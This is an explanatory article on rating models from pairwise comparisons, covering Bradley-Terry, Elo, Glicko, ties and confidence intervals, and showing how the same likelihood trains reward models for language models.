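# Elo, Bradley-Terry and the rating of generative models: how rankings from pairwise comparisons relate to reward learning

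## What a rating from pairwise comparisons is

A rating from pairwise comparisons is a number that summarises how often a competitor wins, and against whom, when competitors meet two at a time. Chess federations rate players this way. Evaluators of generative models, which produce text or pictures, show a judge two responses to the same request, record which one the judge prefers, and compute a number for each model from many such comparisons. The order of the numbers ranks the models, and the gap between two of them predicts how often one will beat the other. Most of these ratings use a statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, and a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo made familiar in chess. Developers of language models also use the Bradley-Terry formula to train networks that predict which responses people will prefer.

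### Why evaluators ask which of two is better

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it has much more trouble judging a cover letter or a piece of advice, because many different responses would do and some are plainly better than others. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) gave this difficulty as their reason for using human votes.

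A person could still mark each response out of ten. Food scientists had tried this with flavour, and Bradley (1953) described the problems in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*. Tasters use the same scale differently. One spreads marks over the whole range while another stays inside a narrow band, and two tasters with equally wide bands may centre them in different places. Marks also depend on which other samples are being tasted. Bradley quoted two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who had repeatedly seen a wide gap between the average scores of two samples shrink when a third, better sample was added. They called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" unless the taster also had several reference samples at fixed points on it.

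Pairwise comparison removes the need for a common scale, because the judge only has to decide which of two samples is better. However, the result does not show how much better the winner was. Bradley thought this loss acceptable where differences are small and hard to detect, since a finely divided scale may then suggest more precision than the judgements have. Collecting many votes on the same pair recovers some of the lost information. If one response is only slightly better than the other, judges will disagree, and the split in their votes reflects the size of the difference.

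### Why a win rate can mislead

The simplest summary of such votes is the share of comparisons that each model wins. This is a good way to rank players in a tournament where everybody plays everybody else equally often. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001), the English translation of a paper from the 1920s, opens with chess tournaments of this kind, in which organisers rank the players by games won. Zermelo proved that in such a tournament the order by games won agrees with the order by strength under his formula, as *Introductory note to 1928* (Glickman) recounts.

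Evaluations of generative models are rarely balanced. Zheng and colleagues first paired chatbots that they expected to be well matched, later switched to uniform random pairing, and added one more chatbot near the end, so some pairs met far more often than others. When pairings are unbalanced, a competitor can score well by facing weak opponents. Elo (1978) made the same point about chess in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, where he noted that a player's total reflects only their performance against the opponents they happened to meet.

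An invented example shows the error. Four models play 300 games in total. A plays only B, D plays only C, and B and C also play each other.

| Model | Record | Win rate | Score | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60–40 against B | 60% | 2.60 | 1452 |
| B | 40–60 against A, 90–10 against C | 65% | 2.20 | 1382 |
| C | 10–90 against B, 20–80 against D | 15% | 0 | 1000 |
| D | 80–20 against C | 80% | 1.39 | 1241 |

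Win rate ranks D first and A third, but D has played only C, the weakest model in the group. B beat C more heavily than D did, and A has a winning record against B. A beats B at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B beats C at odds of 9, so A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5. D beats C at odds of only 4, so A should beat D at odds of 13.5 / 4, or about 3.4. That is a 77% chance of winning, although the two have never played. The last two columns of the table give the Bradley-Terry ratings derived this way, with C as the reference point.

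### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item with twice the strength of its opponent wins two times in three. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, the score $\theta_i = \ln p_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_i$ turns the formula into

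$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. $\sigma(x)$ equals one half at $x = 0$ and approaches one as $x$ grows and zero as $x$ becomes very negative. In the second form, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the difference between the two scores, because the odds equal the ratio of the two strengths and taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference.

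The formula therefore guarantees that odds multiply, as they did in the example of the four models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with the converse argument that if each item has a single strength and odds multiply along a chain, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Requiring odds to multiply in this way is a strong assumption. Ten items form 45 pairs, which would need 45 separate probabilities if each pair could vary freely, but the Bradley-Terry model has only nine independent numbers.

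Because the model gives each item a single strength, it can predict the result of a comparison that nobody has run. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reanalysed a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which no taster had compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted strengths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which imply that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. Bradley also checked the formula against the votes for the five pairs that tasters did compare and found no reason to doubt it, though this was a weak test because the formula has three free numbers. In his wider experience of food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked and that swayed the judges whenever it was present.

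### A score has meaning only within its pool

Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, because every difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$ stays the same. This is equivalent to multiplying every strength $p_i$ by the same constant. The votes therefore cannot determine the level of the scores, and whoever computes them has to choose one. Bradley made the strengths add up to 1, Zermelo made them add up to 100 in his worked example, and Glickman describes the modern practice of making the scores add up to zero. C's score of 0 in the table above is also an arbitrary choice.

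A rating is relative to a pool of competitors. If a leaderboard holds the average score at zero and a strong model is added, the scores of all the older models drop even though none of them has become worse. Two leaderboards with no model in common have unrelated zero points, so a higher score on one is not evidence of a better model. The same problem can arise within a single leaderboard if no comparison links one group of models to another. The analyst can then raise or lower all the scores in one group by the same amount without changing how well the ratings fit the votes. For this reason, Bradley required that an unbalanced experiment at least be connected.

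### Elo points

Leaderboards rarely print the raw scores, which are small decimals and often negative. They stretch them and add a constant:

$$R_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i + c \approx 173.7\,\theta_i + c.$$

The results are Elo points. The factor of 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 makes every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

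A gap of 100 points gives the stronger side an expected win rate of 64%, and a gap of 200 points gives it 76%. A gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%, and a gap of 800 points gives 99%. A model that leads by 10 points should win only 51.4% of the time, so it takes a great many votes to detect the difference. On the first leaderboard that Zheng and colleagues published, the top chatbot had 1169 points and the bottom one had 858. That gap of 311 points implies a win rate of 86% for the leader. Ratings of 2169 and 1858 would imply the same win rate, because only the gap matters.

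Elo ratings have four digits because Elo kept two conventions that chess players were already used to, 2000 as a reference point and 200 points as the width of a class of players. He remarked that the four digits were never meant to imply four-digit accuracy, and that only differences between ratings have real significance for probabilities.

### From Thurstone to Elo

The idea behind these ratings comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that no physical instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he started from the fact that the same observer may choose differently when shown the same pair again. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the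 stronger impression at that moment. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the observer's choice changes, so Thurstone could calculate the distance between them from the proportion of votes each specimen received. The simplest version of his law assumes that the impressions of all specimens vary independently and follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal spread. Under that assumption, a 75% majority puts two specimens about 0.95 apart, in units of the spread of one impression. Later in life, in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called this unit "frankly subjective" and saw the law's independence from physical measurement as perhaps its principal characteristic.

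Thurstone was more careful than many of his successors about applying his law of comparative judgment to groups. The law applied first to one observer who judges the same pair many times. To extend it to a group in which each member judges a pair once, he had to assume that the group was not divided into camps with prejudices for or against particular features of the items being compared.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to the problem from chess, in a paper that Glickman dates to 1928 and others to 1929. He stated the formula $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ without deriving it. His contribution was a way to use it on uneven schedules, by choosing the strengths that make the recorded results as probable as possible. He gave a procedure for computing these strengths and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. Hardly anyone in the field noticed the paper, and the earliest mention Glickman could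 find in the literature on paired comparisons dates from 1955.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already rediscovered the formula in 1952 while working on taste tests. Tasters tire quickly, so experimenters comparing many samples serve them in small groups, called incomplete blocks, the smallest of which is a pair. Bradley and Terry added methods for analyzing the results, most importantly a test of whether the differences between samples exceed what chance would produce. They also advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, because differences on that scale can be read like distances on a ruler (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*).

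One of their small examples supports Thurstone's worry. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the meat from the first diet in one comparison out of ten, the second judge in seven out of ten. When the results were pooled, the diets had 8, 12 and 10 wins, so they looked nearly equal. The pooled ratings were a fair average of the two judges' preferences but described neither judge well. Bradley later traced most of the effect of diet to the disagreement between the judges.

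In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a theory of choice. His choice axiom, which Hamilton and colleagues describe, implies that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. If people choosing among three responses pick them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the first two must keep their ratio of two to one when the third is removed. It follows that each option has a strength, and that the chance of choosing it equals its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Luce thus based the formula on an assumption about how people choose and extended it to any number of options, although he accepted that complicated choices, which people make in stages, may violate the axiom.

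Bradley found that Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic curve give very similar results in practice. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that Thurstone's account yields exactly Luce's rule if its fluctuations follow a double-exponential distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes the usual preference for the logistic version to easier computation and to its heavier tails, which give upsets a higher probability.

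Elo applied the theory to chess ratings. In 1959 he became chairman of a committee to review the ratings of the United States Chess Federation, which has used his system since 1960. The World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Earlier authors had analysed finished experiments, but Elo needed ratings for tens of thousands of players whose strength changed from year to year. He therefore devised a rule that adjusts a player's rating after each event according to how far the result differs from the expected one. He also defined the width of the traditional 200-point class as one standard deviation of a player's performances.

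Elo's basic assumption was Thurstone's, that a player's performances follow a normal curve. Today's leaderboards use a logistic curve instead, which makes their version of Elo an application of the Bradley-Terry model. Later writers often describe Elo's own system that way too. The two curves give similar predictions until the rating gap becomes large. At 400 points, the favourite wins 92% of games on the normal curve and 91% on the logistic. At 800 points, the underdog wins about one game in 430 on the normal curve and one in 101 on the logistic. Zheng and colleagues used the logistic curve, so for chatbots an Elo rating and a Bradley-Terry score are the same quantity in different units.

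In all of this work the rated item was a competitor that took part in many comparisons, but the formula works equally well when each response has its own score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a reward model as a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt so that the response people preferred receives the higher number, and they take $\sigma$ of the difference between the two numbers as the probability of that preference.

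## Theory: how ratings are computed from wins, losses and ties

In the four-model example, multiplying odds along the chain gave every rating exactly because only one route connected any two models. Most records contain loops. If A and C had also played each other, the odds from those games would usually differ from the odds implied by their games against B, and then no set of scores would match all three results. The usual solution is Zermelo's method, now called maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the whole record most probable.

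### Actual wins and expected wins

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times they met. Write $P_{ij}$ for $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, the predicted chance that $i$ wins, and leave ties aside for the moment. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its results. The logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

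$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln P_{ij}.$$

The slope of the logistic function at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ therefore changes $\ln P_{ij}$ at the rate $1 - P_{ij}$ and $\ln P_{ji}$ at the rate $-P_{ij}$. Adding these up over all of $i$'s games gives the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_j \left[ w_{ij}(1 - P_{ij}) - w_{ji} P_{ij} \right] = W_i - \sum_j n_{ij} P_{ij}.$$

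Here $W_i$ is the number of games that model $i$ won, and the last sum is the number it was expected to win under the current scores. If a model has won more often than expected, raising its score makes the observed results more probable. At the best fit, every model's actual wins equal its expected wins.

For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the fitted ratings depend on the results only through each model's total number of wins. A win over the strongest opponent therefore counts the same as a win over the weakest. A hard schedule still helps a model's rating, because it lowers the model's expected number of wins.

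Suppose A beats B in seven games out of ten, B beats C in seven out of ten, and A and C never meet. A's seven wins must equal $10 P_{AB}$, so $P_{AB} = 0.7$, and likewise $P_{BC} = 0.7$. These values also match B's ten wins, since $3 + 7 = 10$. The gap between A and B is $\ln(7/3) = 0.847$, or about 147 Elo points, and the gap between B and C is the same. The gap between A and C is therefore about 294 points, which gives A a predicted $49/58$, or 84.5%, chance of beating C.

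If A and C also play ten games and A wins seven, A has 14 wins in 20 games, B has 10 and C has 6. No scores can give 70% for all three pairs. The best-fitting scores give A a 64% chance of beating B, B a 64% chance of beating C, and A a 76% chance of beating C. The gap between A and C falls to 200 points.

### Computing the batch fit

Any program for logistic regression can find these scores. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The data has one row for each comparison and one column for each model, with $+1$ for the model on the left, $-1$ for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the model on the left wins. The fitted weights are the scores, so each row's weighted sum is the difference between the two models' scores. In the first version of the example, ten rows are $(1, -1, 0)$, and seven of them have the outcome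 1.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, notes that a constant term in this regression measures home advantage if the columns are set up properly. In chatbot comparisons, it would measure any advantage a model gets from having its response appear on the left.

Zermelo's own procedure needs only arithmetic. Setting the gradient to zero and rearranging it in terms of the strengths $p_i = e^{\theta_i}$ gives a rule that the analyst applies to each model in turn until the numbers stop changing:

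$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(p_i + p_j)}.$$

Hunter explained why each step improves the fit. He replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current strengths and is never above it. Each strength has its own terms in the simpler function, so a short formula gives the maximum, and that formula is Zermelo's rule. Moving to the maximum of this lower function must also raise the log-likelihood.

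The rule is reliable but often slow. In the first version of the example, with all strengths starting at 1, two passes bring the ratio of A's strength to B's to 1.63 and the ratio of B's to C's to 2.10, when both should reach 2.33. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, grouped the terms of the same equation differently:

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j/(p_i + p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i + p_j)}.$$

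This version reaches the exact answer to the example in two passes. On simulated records of 50,000 games among 1,000 players, Newman's rule took 12 passes on average and Zermelo's took 1,270. The advantage was smaller on real records, where Zermelo's rule took from about 3 times as many passes as Newman's (for a season of American football) to 41 times as many (for a study in which people judged ages from photographs).

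All these methods produce the same scores because the log-likelihood, as a function of $\theta$, has at most one peak when comparisons link all the models. The choice between them is therefore a matter of convenience, and computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Ustalov (2024), in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, fitted scores to 1.7 million votes on 129 chatbots in about 1.2 seconds on a desktop processor. One pass of online Elo over the same votes took about 1.3 seconds.

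### Online Elo

Online Elo uses one game at a time. Let $s$ be 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if $j$ wins. For a single game, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $s - P_{ij}$ for $i$'s score and the negative of that for $j$'s. Moving both scores a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the gradient gives

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(s - P_{ij}), \qquad \theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,(s - P_{ij}).$$

In Elo points, the same rule adds $K(s - P_{ij})$ to one rating and subtracts it from the other, where $K = 173.7\,\eta$. The familiar chess setting $K = 32$ corresponds to a step size $\eta$ of about 0.184 in $\theta$, and $K = 4$ to about 0.023. Machine-learning researchers call this method stochastic gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats $K$ as a learning rate, and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024)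 describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. The Elo update matches the gradient step exactly only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Arpad Elo originally assumed, the gradient has an extra factor that changes with the rating gap.

Each update depends on the current ratings, so the order of the games affects the result. Let models A and B start at 1000 with $K = 32$. If A wins the first game, the ratings become 1016 and 984, and A's expected chance of winning the next game is 54.6%. If A then loses, it loses 17.5 points and finishes at about 998.5. If A loses first and wins second, it finishes at about 1001.5. A batch fit to both games gives the two models equal scores in either order.

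Longer records can produce much larger differences. If A beats B seven times and then loses three times, online Elo with $K = 32$ ends with A ahead by 43 points. If the three losses come first, it ends with A ahead by 127. The batch fit puts A ahead by 147 in either order.

A smaller $K$ reduces the effect of order but makes the ratings slower to respond. When two equally strong models keep playing each other, any gap between their ratings shrinks on average by a fraction of about $\eta/2$ per game, so it halves in about seven games at $K = 32$ and in about 60 at $K = 4$. Each result also adds noise, which keeps the gap fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$, or about 75 points at $K = 32$ and 26 at $K = 4$.

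Online Elo gives older games less and less influence, which is appropriate when skill changes. A chess player who has improved since last year should have a rating that depends mostly on recent games. A frozen model has the same skill in every game, so discounting the early ones throws away information. When Zheng and colleagues replaced online Elo with a batch fit, they gave this reason and also noted that they had every vote on file. Their voting site, now called Arena, still uses an online version for some related projects. Arena describes that version's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback, since the scores can follow a change in the votes but never settle on the true values.

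Although Elo handles games one at a time, Olesker-Taylor proved that it learns the scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

### When no finite scores fit best

If A beats B three times and never loses, the probability of that record is $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)^3$. This probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. The same thing can happen when a group of models has beaten some models outside the group and never lost to any outsider. Hunter points out that each doubling of all the strengths in the undefeated group makes the record more probable.

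The mathematician L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique, finite batch fit exists exactly when every group of models smaller than the whole pool has lost at least once to a model outside the group. The condition fails if a model has no losses. It also fails if a model has no wins, since the others have then never lost to it. If the pool splits into two groups that have never met, the condition fails again, and the best fit is not unique.

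Real data often violate this condition. Hunter fitted a version of the model for races to a season of American stock-car racing and had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they finished last in every race they entered. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from a record of contests in a South African reserve.

An analyst who wants to keep every competitor can add regularisation, a term that penalises extreme scores. Newman does this by assuming, before seeing any results, that a player's chance of beating an average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is mathematically the same as adding two imaginary games against an average player to everyone's record, one won and one lost. A model that has beaten its only opponent 3–0 then leads by about 314 points, with a predicted win rate of 86%. After 30 wins and no losses, the lead is about 642 points and the predicted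 win rate 97.6%. The imaginary games matter less as real ones accumulate. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, has a similar effect.

Regularisation always produces ratings, even when the votes don't determine them. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, the groups' relative positions come entirely from the assumption that every model is probably near the average, and the leaderboard won't show this. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) also showed that weakening the regularisation penalty can make the standard algorithms arbitrarily slow.

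Rating a large pool does not require comparing every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs for pools with randomly chosen pairings. As the number of items $n$ grows, the batch fit recovers all the scores accurately if each item meets on the order of $\ln n$ opponents. With far fewer, some items are likely to have no link to the rest.

### Ratings with a built-in uncertainty

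Online Elo uses the same $K$ for a player with five games as for one with five thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called this the system's fundamental weakness, because Elo treats every rating as equally precise. His Glicko system of the mid-1990s gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glicko-2 adds a third, the volatility, which measures how much the player's true skill tends to change.

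Glicko-2 processes the games of a rating period together. In the form given by an online encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *glicko rating system*, the update for a player with score $\theta$, deviation $\phi$ and volatility $\omega$ is

$$\frac{1}{\phi'^2} = \frac{1}{\phi^2 + \omega^2} + \frac{1}{v}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \phi'^2 \sum_j g(\phi_j)\,(s_j - E_j).$$

Here $v$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the period's games were the only evidence, $s_j$ is the result against opponent $j$, and $E_j$ is the expected result. The factor $g(\phi_j)$ is at most 1 and gives less weight to games against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. Apart from this factor, the update is Elo's rule with $\phi'^2$ in place of the fixed step $\eta$, so a player's rating moves further when it is less certain. A deviation of 75 points corresponds to a $K$ of about 32, and one of 26 points to a $K$ of about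 4.

A frozen model's skill does not change, so its volatility should be zero and its deviation can only shrink. If a new model starts with a deviation of 350 points, the maximum in Glickman's system, and plays evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, its deviation is about 35 points after 100 games. After 1,000 games it is about 11, which corresponds to a $K$ of 0.7. Every game ends up with roughly equal influence, much as in a regularised batch fit.

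If the volatility is above zero, the deviation has a floor and grows again between periods. The growth makes sense for a chess player who returns after a year away, but it would make a chatbot's rating less certain just because nobody had voted on it lately. In the original Glicko system, a constant $c$ controls this growth, and according to R Documentation's *glicko* page, users can set it to zero.

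TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match players on Xbox Live, represents what is known about each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Like Thurstone's model, it assumes that a player's performance in a game varies around their skill and that the better performance wins. After each game, it uses Bayes' rule to update both players' curves. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes this calculation as passing messages along a graph that links skills to performances and performances to the result. As in Glicko-2, a rating changes more when it is uncertain or when the result is surprising.

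For a fixed set of frozen models with a complete record of votes, these systems add little to a batch fit with confidence intervals. They are more useful when ratings have to change after every vote, or when the organisers want to show voters the pairs whose order is least certain. They may also help when a model is not really frozen. Zheng and colleagues observe that companies can alter a hosted model without notice, so they treated each dated version as a separate competitor where they could.

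### Ties

Voters often find two responses equally good, and the simplest way to handle such a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Elo's rule does this with $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and Zheng and colleagues did the same in their batch fit. The gradient is still the actual total minus the expected total, where each total is now wins plus half the ties.

The half-win method doesn't specify the probability of a tie. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives a probability model in which Elo's update with half-wins is a gradient step on the log-likelihood. In that model, $i$ wins with probability $P_{ij}^2$, loses with probability $(1-P_{ij})^2$, and ties with probability $2P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$, as if each comparison consisted of two independent rounds and a split counted as a tie. Two equally strong generative models would therefore be expected to tie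 half the time, regardless of how often voters actually choose a tie.

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate the frequency of ties from the data. Rao and Kupper (1967) imagined a judge who estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is too small. With $\kappa > 1$ and $\ln \kappa$ as the threshold, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + \kappa p_j}.$$

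The probability that $j$ wins has the same form with the two strengths exchanged, and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) : P(j \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) = p_i : p_j : \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}.$$

In both models, ties are most common between equally rated competitors and become rare as the rating gap widens. Among votes that are not ties, Davidson's model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry odds.

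To see the effect on ratings, suppose A beats B 60 times, loses 20 times and ties 20 times.

| Treatment of ties | Score gap | Elo points | Tie rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.10 | 191 | not modelled |
| Half a win each | 0.85 | 147 | 50%, fixed by the implied model |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.90 | 156 | 24%, estimated |
| Davidson | 1.10 | 191 | 22%, estimated |

The same 100 votes produce gaps from 147 to 191 points because the gaps measure different quantities. When ties count as half-wins, 147 points means that A takes 70% of the available score. In Davidson's model, 191 points means that A wins 75% of the votes that are not ties. Ratings from leaderboards that treat ties differently are therefore not comparable, even if the leaderboards rank the same models. The treatment of ties has less effect on the order of the models. When every pair meets equally often, half-wins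 and Davidson's model both rank the models by wins plus half of ties.

A tie can also hide how good the two responses were. Zheng and colleagues report that the voting site offered a "both are bad" button as well as a "tie" button, but none of these formulas distinguishes two excellent responses from two useless ones.

### Confidence intervals

The ratings in the three-model example are very uncertain when each pair has played only ten games. The data determine the scores more precisely when the log-likelihood has a sharper peak. For a pair that has met $n$ times, the curvature at the peak is $nP(1-P)$, which is 2.1 for ten games at 70%. The standard error of the gap is $1/\sqrt{2.1} = 0.69$, or 120 Elo points. If A and C have not met, the gap between them is the sum of two independently estimated gaps, so its standard error is 170 points. The 95% interval for this gap is −38 to 627 points,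 which puts A's win rate against C, predicted at 84.5%, between 45% and 97%. With 100 times as many games, the standard errors would be ten times smaller.

In a larger pool, the analyst computes a matrix of curvatures and inverts it to obtain the standard errors, which depend on which score is fixed at zero. Hunter fixed the score of Cameron, a racing driver who had entered one race, so Cameron's standard error was zero. The drivers who had entered all 36 races had standard errors of about 1.05, mostly because of the uncertainty about Cameron's ability. To judge whether one model is better than another, an analyst therefore needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap can be misleading.

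The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure for online Elo in which the analyst randomly draws as many votes as the original record contains, with replacement, and recomputes the ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of each model's ratings form its confidence interval. Zheng and colleagues also applied the bootstrap to the batch fit and concluded that their earlier intervals, from repeated runs of online Elo on shuffled votes, had been too wide.

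Hunter warns that with few votes, a simulated record can violate Ford's condition. If a model has won nine of ten games against its only opponent, about 35% of the resamples will contain no loss, and in those its fitted score will be infinite unless the analyst adds regularisation.

The curvature method assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Sandwich standard errors don't, and the reason follows from the gradient. Let $g_t(\theta)$ be the gradient for vote $t$, and let $\theta^*$ be the scores that would fit best if the supply of votes were unlimited. At $\theta^*$ the average gradient is zero by definition, whether or not any set of scores predicts the true win rates. The fitted scores $\hat\theta$ make the average gradient zero over the $T$ votes in the record. If $H$ is the average curvature per vote, with one score fixed so that $H$ has an inverse, then in a large sample

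$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta^*).$$

The error is therefore an average of independent terms with mean zero, and by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a normal distribution. If $G$ is the covariance of the individual gradients, the covariance of the fitted scores is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}.$$

The name comes from the position of $G$ between two copies of $H^{-1}$. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, $G$ equals $H$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Otherwise the two matrices differ, but the analyst can still estimate both from the votes. Zheng and colleagues credit the result to Huber (1967) and White (1982). They chose sandwich intervals over bootstrap intervals because a simulation showed that the sandwich intervals were narrower in large samples.

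The votes need to be independent, but the record Zheng and colleagues analysed had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. If one person's votes tend to reflect the same preferences, the usual correction is to sum each voter's gradients before estimating $G$.

Sandwich intervals are valid for $\theta^*$, but when the model is wrong, $\theta^*$ depends on how often each pair meets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 70% of the time. If A and C never meet, the best-fitting rating gap between them is 294 points. If all three pairs meet equally often, it is 200. With enough votes, each schedule would give a narrow interval around its own value. Zheng and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so that their scores estimate the best-fitting scores for a schedule in which every pair meets equally often.

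## Theory: the same likelihood in reward learning

The likelihood that rates generative models on a leaderboard also trains reward models, which score single responses. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y^+$ for the response that a judge preferred, and $y^-$ for the other one. The Bradley-Terry probability of this preference is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the total of

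$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the preference data.

### When the loss is a leaderboard fit

Suppose that a reward model can see only which generative model wrote a response, so that $r(x,y) = \theta_i$ for every response by model $i$. A comparison that $i$ won against $j$ then adds $-\ln \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = -\ln P_{ij}$ to the loss. There are $w_{ij}$ such comparisons, so the total is

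$$-\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln P_{ij} = -\ell(\theta).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the batch fit, so the scores that minimise it also maximise the likelihood. In the four-model example, this restricted reward model would reproduce the gaps between the ratings in the table.

Online Elo has a counterpart too. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to a recorded preference. One step of gradient descent changes the network's weights $w$ as follows:

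$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-P)\,\big[\nabla_w r(x,y^+) - \nabla_w r(x,y^-)\big].$$

If the weights are just the scores $\theta_i$, this step is Elo's rule. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so the step also changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the preference data only once, as Elo does, to avoid overfitting.

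Leaderboards and reward learning differ more in their data than in their formula. Comparing two responses from the same generative model adds nothing to a leaderboard, because both responses have the same score by definition and the loss is $\ln 2$ whatever the ratings are. Reward learning usually relies on such pairs. The developer samples two responses from the policy and asks a judge which is better, so all the information comes from differences between responses that a leaderboard's ratings don't capture.

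### Steps between a leaderboard and a reward model

Analysts can move partway from one use to the other by keeping one constant per model and adding a term for style, $r(x,y) = \theta_i + b\,f(x,y)$, where $f$ might be 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter. Arena's style control has this form. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time when A's response is longer and 50% of the time when B's is. Then $\theta_A - \theta_B + b = \ln 3$ and $\theta_A - \theta_B - b = 0$, so A's lead and the advantage of length are both 0.55, or 95 Elo points. If A writes the longer response in 80% of comparisons, it wins 70% overall, and a fit without the length term would put it 147 points ahead.

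A larger step is to let each model's score depend on the prompt, as in leaderboards that rank models separately for each request. The last step is to make the score depend on the text itself rather than on which model wrote it.

| Form of $r(x,y)$ | Responses that must share a score | What same-prompt comparisons leave free |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_i$ | All responses by model $i$ | One constant |
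| $\theta_i + b\,f(x,y)$ | Responses by $i$ with the same style features | One constant |
| $\theta_i(x)$ | Responses by $i$ to prompt $x$ | One constant per prompt |
| Any function of $x$ and $y$ | None | One constant per prompt |

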